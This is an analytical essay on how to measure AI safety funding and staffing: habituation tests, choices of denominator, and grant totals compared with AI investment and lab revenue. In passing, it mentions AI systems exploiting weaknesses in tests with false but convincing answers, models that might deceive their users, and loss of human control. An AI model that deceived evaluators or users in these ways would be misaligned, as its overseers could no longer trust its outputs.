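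extra funding after release *i* = size of jump *i* × (*a* + *b* × *i*) + error

Here *i* is 1 for the first release, 2 for the second and so on. Habituation requires a response that starts positive and then weakens, so *a* + *b* must be above zero and *b* must be below zero.

Chance could produce a negative *b*. Andrews and Farboodi checked for the same risk by drawing 5,000 sets of random dates, with as many in each year as there were real releases, and counting how often the random dates produced equally large changes in yields. After a correction for the number of bonds tested, the probability was about 4% for windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release and rose to 13% for windows of 30, because longer windows include more unrelated news. A study of grants would need windows of months, and three or four yearly totals are far too few to estimate *a* and *b* with any confidence.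 Researchers would need the date of every grant, or a much stronger effect than the one in the bond market.

The bond study also provides a little evidence on whether responses fade. Andrews and Farboodi split their sample into three periods (up to the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025), and in each one yields fell around the releases that brought general AI nearer. Investors had not obviously stopped reacting, though each period has too few releases to rule out a gradual decline. Bond yields are also not a safety resource, so while they show that a society can still notice AI releases in the third year of a boom, they don't show what it does about them.

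Researchers could also compare new funders with older ones. An older foundation has had to decide how to respond to each earlier release, while one that began funding AI safety in 2026 has at most watched them. If repeated decisions weaken the response, the newer foundation should respond more strongly to the same launch. The comparison is imperfect because people who have just entered a field tend to be enthusiastic about it.

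### Other reasons for a weak response

Even a well-designed test might find a weakening response that had nothing to do with habituation. For example, funders may lack the staff to give money away. Luke Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimated that each new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without the new hire, the money would usually stay in an account for another year.

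Readers of the post were sceptical. One named five organisations that could each use another $10 million well, and said that the Survival and Flourishing Fund manages with temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two. Muehlhauser answered that some organisations could spend more, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and that new staff would spend much of their time planning new projects and finding people to lead them. The shortage therefore depends partly on how choosy a funder is. It should still look different from habituation in the data, because the money set aside for safety would jump after a release even if the grants did not.

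Saturation is another possibility. If 90% of people tell pollsters that AI worries them, the next release can raise that share by at most ten percentage points. For grants, saturation would mean that the best projects have all the money they can use. Coefficient Giving, however, reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, though it is trying to recruit and so has a reason to say this. Data on good proposals could distinguish the two explanations, because funders run out of good proposals under saturation but leave more of them unfunded under habituation.

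Funders may also act before a release. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding partly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and partly because it expects a wave of new donations that organisations must grow to absorb. The head of its AI safety grantmaking cites rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of coding agents and the revenue of AI companies, not a particular launch. This strong response to AI progress would appear as a steeper trend between releases, so subtracting the trend would remove it. Estimating the trend only from data before the first release avoids that problem, but the projected trend becomes less believable every year. If the trend steepens while the responses to single releases shrink, anticipation is a better explanation than habituation.

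Finally, many budgets are annual. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists what each funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, for example, gave $60 million and expects to give $350 million. A foundation that sets its budget every January cannot respond to an August release until the next year, and a single budget decision would have to reflect all sixteen release dates of 2025.

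Grants that cover several years make this worse. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Counting the whole grant in the year of approval gives $68 million that year and nothing for the next two, which looks like habituation. Spreading it over its term gives about $23 million a year. The grant also renews earlier support, which totaled less than half as much over the previous four years, or under $9 million a year. Only the increase, at least $14 million a year, could count as a new response to recent events.

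## Which denominator answers which question

People hope to learn about more than habituation from figures on AI safety. A foundation may want to know how much research its grants will add, and a regulator may want to know whether a company takes safety seriously. These questions need different figures. The main candidates are the total amount of safety work and its ratio to capability research, to the number of models or users, to an organisation's own budget, or to GDP.

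### No denominator

The total amount of safety work is the right measure if anyone can use a safety result once somebody has found it. For example, a reliable way to tell whether a model is lying would cost the same to discover whether ten companies used it or a thousand, so the size of the industry wouldn't matter. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) considers how well this idea fits AI, drawing on climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

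Total spending can overstate what the field learns when companies don't share their results. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes safety findings that AI companies keep to themselves or publish only after a long embargo. It accepts secrecy for results that could help an attacker, but argues that companies also withhold findings without a good reason. If five companies each spend $10 million solving the same problem in secret, the total is $50 million, but the field has learned no more than it could have for $10 million. A total can also overstate what a charity adds, since a company might have paid for the same work itself.

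### Capability research

Capability research is work on training stronger AI models and finding better training methods. Dividing safety research by capability research shows whether safety is keeping pace. This matters because much safety work has a deadline. A method for controlling a dangerous model is of little use if the model comes first. Existing safety methods can also stop working as models improve. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) warn in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that more capable systems are better at exploiting weaknesses in tests, for example by producing false but convincing answers.

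The same article gives a reason to be cautious about the ratio. Companies can improve capabilities simply by training bigger models with more computing power, but most safety problems can't be solved that way. If a company trains its next model on ten times as many chips, its capability spending may rise almost tenfold while the number of unsolved safety problems rises by two or three. The ratio also depends on prices. If chips became twice as expensive, capability spending could double without any additional research. Counting researchers instead of dollars avoids this problem but leaves out computing power.

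### Models and users

For testing and monitoring, the workload depends on what companies have released. Suppose a company keeps 20 people reviewing suspicious accounts while growing from 10 million users to 100 million. The number of users per reviewer rises from 500,000 to 5 million. The total number of reviewers would show no change, and a comparison with capability research might even show an improvement.

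Testing depends more on the number of models, because a test of one model serves everyone who uses it. But some models need more testing than others. A thousand slightly different versions of the same chatbot, each offered by a different shop, would require less additional testing than a single new model that could plan a cyberattack.

Ratios of safety resources to users mislead when software takes over the monitoring. An automatic filter can check conversations that no reviewer would have had time to read, so companies may have fewer staff per user while detecting more misuse. These ratios also leave out models that companies use only internally, which have no outside users to count, however dangerous they are.

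### An organisation's own budget

How much a company or donor cares about safety is easier to judge from the share of its own budget that it spends on safety, because that share reflects what it gave up. A donor who gives $1 million out of $2 million has made a bigger sacrifice than one who gives $10 million out of $10 billion, though the second gift pays for ten times as much work.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an analysis from January 2026, measures safety's share of the research of leading AI companies. Its author begins with a ranking common in the author's circle, in which Anthropic does the most to make AI go well, but doubts that the share shows what people really want to know. That doubt is reasonable, because a company might do safety research for its reputation or because customers won't buy an unreliable product. A new data centre can also lower a company's share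 even if the company cares about safety as much as before. A foundation that funds only AI safety spends 100% of its grants on it, even if it gives away very little.

Bengio and colleagues use this kind of denominator in a 2024 article in *Science*, which calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety and ethical use. Stuart Russell, whom Harris credits for the 2,000-to-1 ratio, is a co-author.

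An R&D budget makes sense as the denominator because the companies and funders control it, whereas none of them can decide what society as a whole spends. It also leaves out the cost of serving customers, so a company doesn't owe more safety research merely because its products are popular. And a target set as a share of the budget grows with it. According to the article, investment in training the most advanced models triples each year. If R&D budgets grew that fast, a fixed dollar target equal to a third of the budget in one year would be only a ninth of it in the next.

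The fraction is harder to defend. Bengio and colleagues cite the scale of the danger and the shortage of work on it, but give no calculation that leads to a third. They describe a third as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, but if capability research gets the other two thirds, it still gets twice as much. Their definition of safety also includes robustness and reducing bias, so a company could reach a third without studying misalignment. A company could also reach a third by cutting capability research without adding any safety work.

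### GDP

The 1% of GDP benchmark addresses the question of how much consumption society should give up to reduce the danger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that US government agencies put on an average American life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger lies somewhere in the next two decades, that comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year, before accounting for how well the spending works.

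The allowance comes in through a formula for *s*, the share of income that goes to reducing the risk:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones takes a cautious value of 0.01. The risk is 1%, and the value of life, $10 million, is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 1.8%.

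GDP is the natural denominator here because money for safety comes out of consumption, and the benefit is more years of life in which to consume. The formula doesn't include the size of the AI industry, so if AI investment doubled and the danger stayed the same, the recommended amount would not change.

A fuller version of the model, which assumes a 1% risk over ten years and that spending could remove at most half of it, gives 15.8% of GDP. To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The average was 8.1%, and about two thirds of the runs gave at least 1%. A third gave zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) similarly finds that society would pay at least 10% of consumption every year, even at the lowest risk estimates among AI experts. That payment is assumed to remove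 the risk completely, so it is better read as the most that safety could be worth than as a sensible research budget.

Safety spending as a share of GDP can mislead because the best share depends on the size of the risk and the effectiveness of the spending. In the fuller version of the model, the best share rises from 15.8% to 23.2% if the risk doubles, so a country that stayed at 15.8% would spend too little. The best share is 15.8% if spending a year's GDP would remove 50% of the avoidable risk. It is lower if that spending would remove only 20%, because the money achieves less, and also lower at 80%, because less money is enough. A falling share could therefore be a sensible response to safety research becoming either more or less effective.

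*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarises economic models in which a society makes a "pivot to safety" as it gets richer. Extra consumption means less to people who already have plenty, so they become more willing to trade it for survival, much as health care has taken a growing share of spending. On that view, a rich country should spend a larger share of GDP on safety than a poor one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) use the same effect in *Existential Risk and Growth* to argue that faster technological progress can sometimes lower total risk if dangerous technology already exists.

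The GDP benchmark and the one-third recommendation can give very different targets. A third of AI R&D equals 1% of GDP only if AI R&D is 3% of GDP, or about $930 billion a year in the United States. If R&D is smaller than that, 1% of GDP is the more demanding target. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Jones has also suggested a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, to pay for safety research. Unlike the GDP benchmark, such a tax would tie safety funding to the AI industry, so it would raise less money in a slump even if the existing models were as dangerous as before.

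### A crash and a boom

Two thought experiments, a crash and a boom, show how far the measures can diverge. In the crash, AI investment and capability research halve while safety work stays the same. In the boom, safety work doubles while capability research grows tenfold. The other changes in the table are invented but plausible.

| Safety work compared with | Denominator in the crash | Ratio after the crash | Denominator in the boom | Ratio after the boom |
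|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the total) | – | Unchanged | – | 2 times |
| Capability research | Halves | 2 times | 10 times | 0.2 times |
| Users | Unchanged | Unchanged | 4 times | 0.5 times |
| Funders' own budgets | Down 20% | 1.25 times | 8 times | 0.25 times |
| GDP | Down 2% | 1.02 times | Up 3% | 1.94 times |

After the crash, safety's share of AI investment would have doubled, although nobody had done any extra safety work. The teams that monitor users would have the same workload. Safety researchers might benefit, but only if progress slowed, which a fall in investment doesn't guarantee because companies can keep using the data centres they have already built.

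After the boom, safety researchers would produce more, and society would devote nearly twice as large a share of GDP to safety. There would also be five times as much capability research per unit of safety work. Whether the world had become safer would depend on how quickly the capability research produced dangerous models.

### Totals against shares

People who prefer totals can point out that knowledge accumulates. A good safety tool doesn't become worse because a company spends a billion dollars on chips. Much of the spending in the denominator, such as the money for data centres that help people write emails, also has little to do with danger. A donor can increase the total but has almost no influence on what the industry spends.

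The usual reply is that safety knowledge can go out of date, since a test that works on today's models may fail on the next generation. The email example is a good objection to using total AI investment as the denominator, but not to using capability research. Total safety resources may be the right guide for a donor judging what a grant adds, but a poor one for judging whether the world is getting safer.

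The argument for shares is mainly about time. If capability research grows tenfold, dangerous models will probably arrive sooner, and a larger safety effort may have less time to prepare. Ten times the money probably doesn't buy ten times the speed, as supporters of totals argue, but a smaller speed-up could still outweigh the growth in safety work. If the safety effort doubled while progress became three times as fast, safety researchers would have a third of the time and would finish only two thirds as much work before a given model arrived.

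Shares may also affect who wins arguments inside a company. A safety team with 10% of the staff probably has more say over a release than one with 1%. But a small team with the power to stop a release could have more influence than either, and headcount doesn't measure that power.

### A model with both capability and safety knowledge

The danger plausibly depends on how capable AI is and how much people know about making it safe. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) combines the two in a model of one AI company, which divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. At "full speed" the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The company takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts, and its total computing power doubles every six months.

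The hazard is the monthly rate at which catastrophe occurs if it hasn't already. Gan defines catastrophe as a permanent loss of human control over AI.

hazard = (state risk + step risk × speed of capability progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

State risk builds up each month a model is in use, because the model could be misused or act against its developers' intentions. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is itself dangerous. Safety knowledge reduces both, and each additional 0.69 units halves the hazard. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper by the same author, uses the same equation. If *H* is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

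Extra computing power for safety can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also prolongs the state risk at each level. At the allocation where Gan compares the two sources, taking computing power from research reduces the hazard by 25% more than taking it from customers. It also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that becomes available when capability research ends.

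The better source of computing power for extra safety work is the one that removes more hazard for each unit of service that customers lose. This depends on how much of the company's computing power customers could use after capability research ends. If they could use more than 63.5%, the extra computing power should come from customers. At 95%, for example, each month of delay in ending the research would deprive them of a great deal of service. Below 63.5%, capability research should contribute too. This threshold rises to 97.4% if research is assumed to start with 65% of the computing power instead of 50%. It also rises as customers give up more, because the last of their computing power is worth the most to them.

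In the main scenario, customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months. If safety work uses these resources at a constant rate, its share rises to 14.8% and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. Concentrating the safety work early lowers the probability to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against all later risks and customers lose less while the models are weaker. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Also allowing cuts in capability research lowers the 51% by less than one percentage point.

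These probabilities are illustrations rather than forecasts. The 75% and the estimate of how well safety research works both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If safety research were only a quarter as productive, the probability at full speed would be 98%, and nearly tripling safety's share would lower it by about one point. Gan also leaves out how rival companies would react.

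In the best schedule, safety's share of computing power starts at more than a third and falls to 5% by about month 15, when capability is halfway to the endpoint. By then the company has almost six times as much computing power, so the amount that goes to safety falls much less than the share. A shrinking share can therefore be good policy if it starts high, but this argument would not justify an industry letting its share slip from 5% to 2%.

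On shares against totals, the model takes a side from the start. Gan assumes that the speed of learning depends on safety's share of computing power, not on its amount:

learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%)

The first half needs no dedicated computing power, because a company also learns from studying the models it has released. The assumption that learning depends on the safety team's share of the company's chips means that a team with a fixed number of chips learns more slowly as the rest of the company grows. That could be true if experiments on larger models need more chips. In a variant where learning depends on the number of chips rather than the share, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 59% instead of 75%, though the company behaves the same way.

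Both versions apply to the crash and the boom if the company's total computing power changes along with its capability research, halving in the crash or growing tenfold in the boom, and then stays at the new level. In the model, the speed of capability progress depends on the square root of the computing power used for research. The table shows each quantity relative to what it would have been without the crash or boom.

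| | Safety knowledge added per month | Speed of capability progress | Safety knowledge when a given capability arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom, if the share counts | 0.72 | 3.16 | 0.23 |
| Boom, if the amount counts | 1.21 | 3.16 | 0.38 |
| Crash, if the share counts | 1.21 | 0.71 | 1.71 |
| Crash, if the amount counts | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.41 |

Even if only the amount counts, the company is less prepared for each new capability in the boom and better prepared in the crash. The ratio of safety to capability research moves in the right direction in both cases, but it doubles in the crash, which exaggerates the improvement. The total rises in the boom and stays flat in the crash, so it reflects neither change. Better preparation doesn't guarantee a lower risk, because slower progress also means more months of state risk at each level. In Gan's comparison, the extra months outweigh the extra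 knowledge if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as the main scenario assumes.

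## Safety grants compared with AI investment and revenue

Money is the easiest safety resource to follow from year to year, because the largest funder of AI safety, Coefficient Giving, publishes its totals. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to commit over $1 billion by the end of the year. It had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

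These figures cover one funder, and mostly safety in the narrow sense. They leave out spending by AI companies, governments and other donors. They also leave out the funder's biosecurity grants ($30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026), some of which may protect against catastrophic misuse of AI. Adding those grants hardly affects the trend, raising the growth factor for 2025 from 2.09 to 2.10.

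Neither the yearly increases nor the growth rates suggest habituation. Commitments rose by $183 million, or 109%, in 2025, and should rise by at least $649 million, or 185%, in 2026. In March 2026, the funder's chief executive warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, because some teams would be busy helping to start organisations that could use more money later. Six months later, the funder was on course to nearly triple its AI giving. The response was stronger than expected if that warning is taken as the forecast, but the comparison can't show which events persuaded the funder to speed up.

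The same letter reports that grantmaking by the technical AI safety team alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. This is a 3.4-fold increase, so the technical figures show a much faster rise than figures that include security and fieldbuilding.

A commitment is a promise to pay, often over several years. For example, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control AI systems that might deceive their users. If funders paid half of every grant in the year of the award and half the next year, spending would have been about $260 million in 2025 and would reach $676 million in 2026. Spending would therefore grow by a factor of 2.6, compared with 2.85 for commitments. Spending would also lag if commitments fell, so researchers would not feel the whole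 cut until the following year.

### Why grant databases gave lower totals

Outsiders' estimates of the same funder's giving, based on its public list of grants, had been far lower. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* put the funder's AI safety grants for 2024 at $63.6 million, less than 40% of the $168 million. The estimate for all funders was $111.2 million, so the whole field seemed to have received less than this funder alone had committed.

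Part of the gap comes from how the funder labels its grants. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an independent count, included only grants labelled "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", but the funder files some safety work under other labels. For example, it filed a $5,000 grant to update a review of AI safety research under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", according to the entry reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research — Shallow Review of AI Safety Research*. A filter for AI grants would miss it. That grant is tiny, but fieldbuilding grants often carry such labels, and the $168 million includes fieldbuilding.

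The totals also depend on when the grants were counted. The *Brief analysis* counted $28 million of technical safety grants before 2024 was over, while the funder's figure for its technical team that year is $46 million. The *Overview* last updated its data in January 2025, so it would have missed any 2024 grants that the funder listed later.

The *Brief analysis* also reported that technical safety funding had fallen since 2022. Excluding grants for evaluations (tests of what AI models can do), it projected an 83% fall, from $62.1 million in 2022 to $10.8 million in 2024. Evaluations made up 68% of the 2024 total, so leaving them out makes the fall look much steeper. Some of the fall was probably real, though. The chief executive conceded in the letter that the technical team had a "slow start", and database counts show that the funder's AI safety grants fell in absolute terms, from about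 $73 million in 2022 to about $46 million in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT came out.

The databases alone show a 38% rise in giving from 2023 to 2024. Comparing their count for 2023 ($46 million) with the funder's own total for 2024 ($168 million) would wrongly suggest a rise of 265%, because the two figures come from different kinds of record.

### Venture capital and capital spending

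Total venture capital and total capital spending are two common measures of the AI boom. Venture capital is money that investors put into private companies in return for a stake. Capital spending, or capex, is what companies spend on long-lived equipment and buildings, which for technology companies now means mostly data centres.

*AI Investment Doubles to $211B* (2026), a press release from the conference organiser HumanX and the data company Crunchbase, gives the venture funding of AI companies as $114 billion in 2024 and $211 billion in 2025. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, by the blogger Charles Fitzgerald, puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that the four companies spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and expected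 to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. The table uses the midpoint of that range and gives all amounts in millions of dollars.

| Coefficient Giving's commitments divided by | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI venture capital (Crunchbase) | 168 / 114,000 = 0.147% | 351 / 211,000 = 0.166% | 1,000 / 543,000 or more = 0.184% or less |
| Capital spending of four companies | 168 / 251,000 = 0.067% | 351 / 416,000 = 0.084% | 1,000 / 730,000 = 0.137% |

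Safety grants doubled relative to capital spending in two years. With spending placed first, as in the 2,000-to-1 claim, the ratio fell from about 1,500 to 1 to 730 to 1. It fell this quickly because the added grants were large relative to the added spending. In 2026, the four companies are adding about $314 billion of capital spending and Coefficient Giving is adding at least $649 million of grants. The added grants equal 0.21% of the added spending, well above the previous year's 0.084%.

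AI venture funding for 2026 has to be estimated from quarterly figures. *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (Riley, 2026) reports that startups of all kinds raised $305 billion in the first quarter and $205 billion in the second, when AI companies raised more than 70% of the total. In the third quarter AI companies raised $102 billion, or 64% of the total. *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (International Business Times, 2026) describes this as a lower share than in either earlier quarter. AI companies must therefore have raised at least $195 billion in the first quarter and $441 billion over the nine months. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be at least $543 billion. Safety grants of $1 billion would keep pace with AI venture funding if that total came to $601 billion, which is quite possible because AI's share in the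 first quarter may have been well above 64%. The safest reading is that safety's share rose in 2025 and has roughly held since.

The choice of data provider can reverse such a small change. Crunchbase's total for AI venture capital in 2025 is $211 billion, while OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, which uses data from Preqin, gives $258.7 billion. GamesBeat's *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments* reports PitchBook figures that imply about $270 billion. Safety's share rises if Crunchbase's totals are used for both years, but falls from 0.147% to 0.130% if the 2024 grants are divided by Crunchbase's total and the 2025 grants by PitchBook's.

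The OECD does not state a total for 2024, but it gives figures for both years for "IT infrastructure and hosting", a category that includes developers of AI models such as Anthropic. Investment there rose from $47.4 billion to $109.3 billion, while safety grants fell from 0.35% to 0.32% of that investment. Coefficient Giving's safety grants grew more slowly than investment in this category, but faster than AI venture capital as a whole.

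The comparison also depends on the starting year. In the OECD's figures, AI venture capital fell from $257.3 billion in 2021 to $123.6 billion in 2023, then rose to $258.7 billion in 2025. Because the 2021 and 2025 totals are nearly equal, any growth in safety grants between those years raised their ratio to venture capital by about the same factor. From 2023 to 2025, venture capital roughly doubled, so grants would have had to double as well to keep the ratio constant.

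### The revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune (2026) covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's revenue was reportedly $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. That implies about $3.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

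Coefficient Giving hasn't published quarterly totals, so the table compares one-fourth of each year's commitments with revenue for a single quarter. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the year's commitments | 88 | 250 |
| Divided by Anthropic's revenue | 88 / 1,400 = 6.3% | 250 / 17,000 = 1.5% |
| Divided by OpenAI's revenue | 88 / 3,400 = 2.6% | 250 / 10,000 = 2.5% |

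Safety grants held steady relative to OpenAI's revenue but fell by more than three quarters relative to Anthropic's. The grant figures are the same in both rows. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold, which no charity could be expected to match, and the company's commercial success is poor evidence of how anyone responds to danger.

The revenue ratio is more useful for deciding who should pay. A company might find it hard to match charitable grants equal to 6% of its sales. It could match grants equal to 1.5% much more easily, though both companies made operating losses that quarter.

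### Grants, data centres and a few large deals

Safety grants aren't part of venture capital, capital spending or these companies' revenue, so the percentages above compare separate sums spent on different things and aren't shares of a total. A grant mostly pays for people and experiments over a year or two, while infrastructure lasts much longer. Fitzgerald notes that about 65% of Google's recent infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment with useful lives of around six years, and the rest on data centres with useful lives of seven to forty years. A $6 million purchase of servers is therefore closer to spending $1 million a year for six years than to spending $6 million on research in one year.

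Capital spending also includes things that have little to do with AI. Amazon spent $134.7 billion in 2025, but $38 billion of that was outside its cloud computing business, much of it on warehouses and trucks. Google's data centres serve its search engine and YouTube as well as its AI models. Epoch AI finds that capital spending at five large technology companies has grown 72% a year since mid-2023, but notes that the companies don't disclose how much of it goes to AI. If AI's share of the spending is rising, the table overstates safety's gain. That share would have had to double between 2024 and 2026, from 40% to 80% for example, to cancel the gain entirely.

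Year-to-year comparisons of spending have to cover the same companies. For the four companies that spent $416 billion in 2025, the growth factor to 2026 is about 1.75. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, writes that five technology giants could spend up to $828 billion in 2026. Comparing that figure with the four-company total for 2025 would suggest that spending had doubled, partly because it includes a fifth company.

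Adding the denominators together would be worse, because the same dollar could appear once as venture capital for an AI company, again as a cloud company's revenue when the AI company rents computers, and a third time as capital spending when the cloud company builds more data centres to meet the demand. Venture capital alone, however, misses most of what established companies and governments spend. An experimental estimate that the OECD cites puts AI-related investment of all kinds in the European Union at up to €294 billion in 2023, more than twice that year's venture capital for AI firms worldwide.

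A few deals dominate the venture totals. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion in the first half of 2026, which was 43% of all startup funding, according to Riley. Excluding those two companies lowers the minimum for AI venture capital over the first nine months from $441 billion to $224 billion and roughly doubles safety's share. In 2025, the five largest deals made up about a quarter of the OECD's total.

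Safety grant totals are uneven for the same reason. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, is up to 16% of the funder's expected total for 2026. A delay of a few months could have moved it into another year. The August commitments alone equal 0.35% of third-quarter AI venture capital, twice the ratio for 2025, because many grants came in a slow quarter for investment. Yearly figures smooth out some of this variation.

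### Money outside the count

Including other donors could change the numerator. Longview Philanthropy, for instance, directed over $60 million in 2025. The running total on its website rose by $177 million between the end of that year and June 2026, which would come to about $350 million for 2026 if the pace held. Adding these amounts to Coefficient Giving's totals would raise the growth factor for 2026 from 2.85 to about 3.3. By contrast, AI safety grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder, fell from about $30 million in 2023 to $13.2 million in 2024, according to the *Overview*. Totals that combine several funders also need a check for double counting, because large funders often give to smaller ones.

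The largest gap is probably the safety spending of AI companies, which they don't publish. The *Overview* estimates it for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, by multiplying the size of each safety team by an average salary and doubling the result to cover offices, computing and other costs. This gives a total of $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The estimate dates from when the companies were much smaller, and its author suspected even then that it understated their computing costs.

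Company safety budgets could easily exceed the grants by now. If Anthropic spent a hypothetical 1% of its revenue on safety, that would have been $14 million in the third quarter of 2025 and $170 million a year later. Combined with a quarter's worth of Coefficient Giving's commitments, safety money would have grown by a factor of 4.1, compared with 2.85 for the grants alone. If companies had instead cut their safety teams while charities expanded, the total would have grown more slowly than the grants, and grant data alone can't be used to tell which has happened.

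Some companies don't fit neatly into either safety funding or AI investment. Safe Superintelligence, a startup that aims to build safe AI far more capable than people, raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times. That funding round was five times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit all year. Counting it as safety funding would raise safety's share, while counting it as AI investment would lower it.

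Government funding announcements are hard to add to yearly totals. In April 2023 the United Kingdom announced £100 million, roughly $125 million, for a taskforce that later became its AI Security Institute, without specifying how many years the money had to last. The full amount would exceed the *Overview*'s estimate for all funders in 2024, but spread over five years it would be $25 million a year. The US National Science Foundation planned $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, so adding the full $20 million to Coefficient Giving's own grants would count the $5 million twice.

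### What the money buys

A budget in dollars records how much funders gave, and the amount of research depends on prices. The usual correction is to deflate, which means dividing the budget by an index of how much prices have risen:

real budget = budget in dollars / price index

If a budget doubles while prices rise by 25%, the index is 1.25 and the real budget has grown by 60%.

Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that there is no comprehensive measure of prices for AI-specific goods and services, so it adjusts AI investment for US consumer prices. The adjusted figures show how much the money could have bought of things like food or housing, but not how many chips or researchers it paid for. The adjustment also doesn't change the ratio of two dollar amounts from the same year, because it divides both by the same number.

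The costs of safety research matter, and the AI boom is raising some of them. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget more for computing and for salaries that can attract the best people. According to the chief executive's letter, some of the people the funder itself tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a large AI company.

Suppose a safety organisation spends $6 million a year on salaries and $4 million on computing. Salaries then rise by half. The computing bill for a useful experiment triples, because results from small, old models no longer reveal much about the newest ones. The same amount of research now costs:

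$6 million × 1.5 + $4 million × 3 = $21 million

Costs have risen by a factor of 2.1, almost exactly as much as Coefficient Giving's commitments grew in 2025. If costs had risen this much across the whole field, the extra $183 million would have bought no extra research. Rising costs are less likely to have cancelled out the growth since then, because they would have had to rise sixfold in two years for the $1 billion of 2026 to buy no more than the $168 million of 2024.

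The computing part of that example isn't ordinary inflation, since a given amount of computing power has become much cheaper over the years. An index of chip prices might show that safety budgets buy more than before, while an index based on the cost of an up-to-date experiment could show that they buy less. Which index is right depends on whether findings from small models hold for large ones. To the extent that they do, safety researchers can keep using cheap models and benefit from falling prices. Otherwise, their costs rise with the size of the models that companies build.

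Prices affect the denominator as well. *Big tech AI spending approaches 650 billion amid financial pressures* reports an estimate by the bank RBC Capital Markets that about $98 billion of infrastructure spending in 2026 comes from higher memory prices rather than more hardware. Subtracting that from the four companies' $730 billion leaves about $632 billion, which is only a rough figure because RBC used a total closer to $600 billion. If safety research also cost 40% more in 2026 than in 2025, $1 billion would buy what $714 million bought the year before, and the adjusted ratio for 2026 would be 714 / 632,000, or 0.113%. That is still higher than the 0.084% of 2025, but the rise is little more than half the unadjusted rise.

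## Safety staff compared with AI company workforces

Unlike spending, staff counts are not inflated by rising prices. Stephen McAleese has published two counts of the AI safety field in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the work of one full-time person or the same amount of work split among part-timers. In 2022 McAleese estimated about 300 FTEs in technical AI safety research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. By September 2025 the estimates were about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs.

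The total rose from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or 40% a year. McAleese's own growth rates are lower, at 21% a year for technical staff (from a curve fitted to the numbers since 2010) and about 30% for non-technical staff. The difference comes largely from how McAleese counted staff.

### A list of safety organisations

McAleese searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites. McAleese used team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work to estimate how many people at each one worked on safety, and called the final number an "intuitive guess". The technical list has 70 entries, from the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 FTEs down to researchers who work alone.

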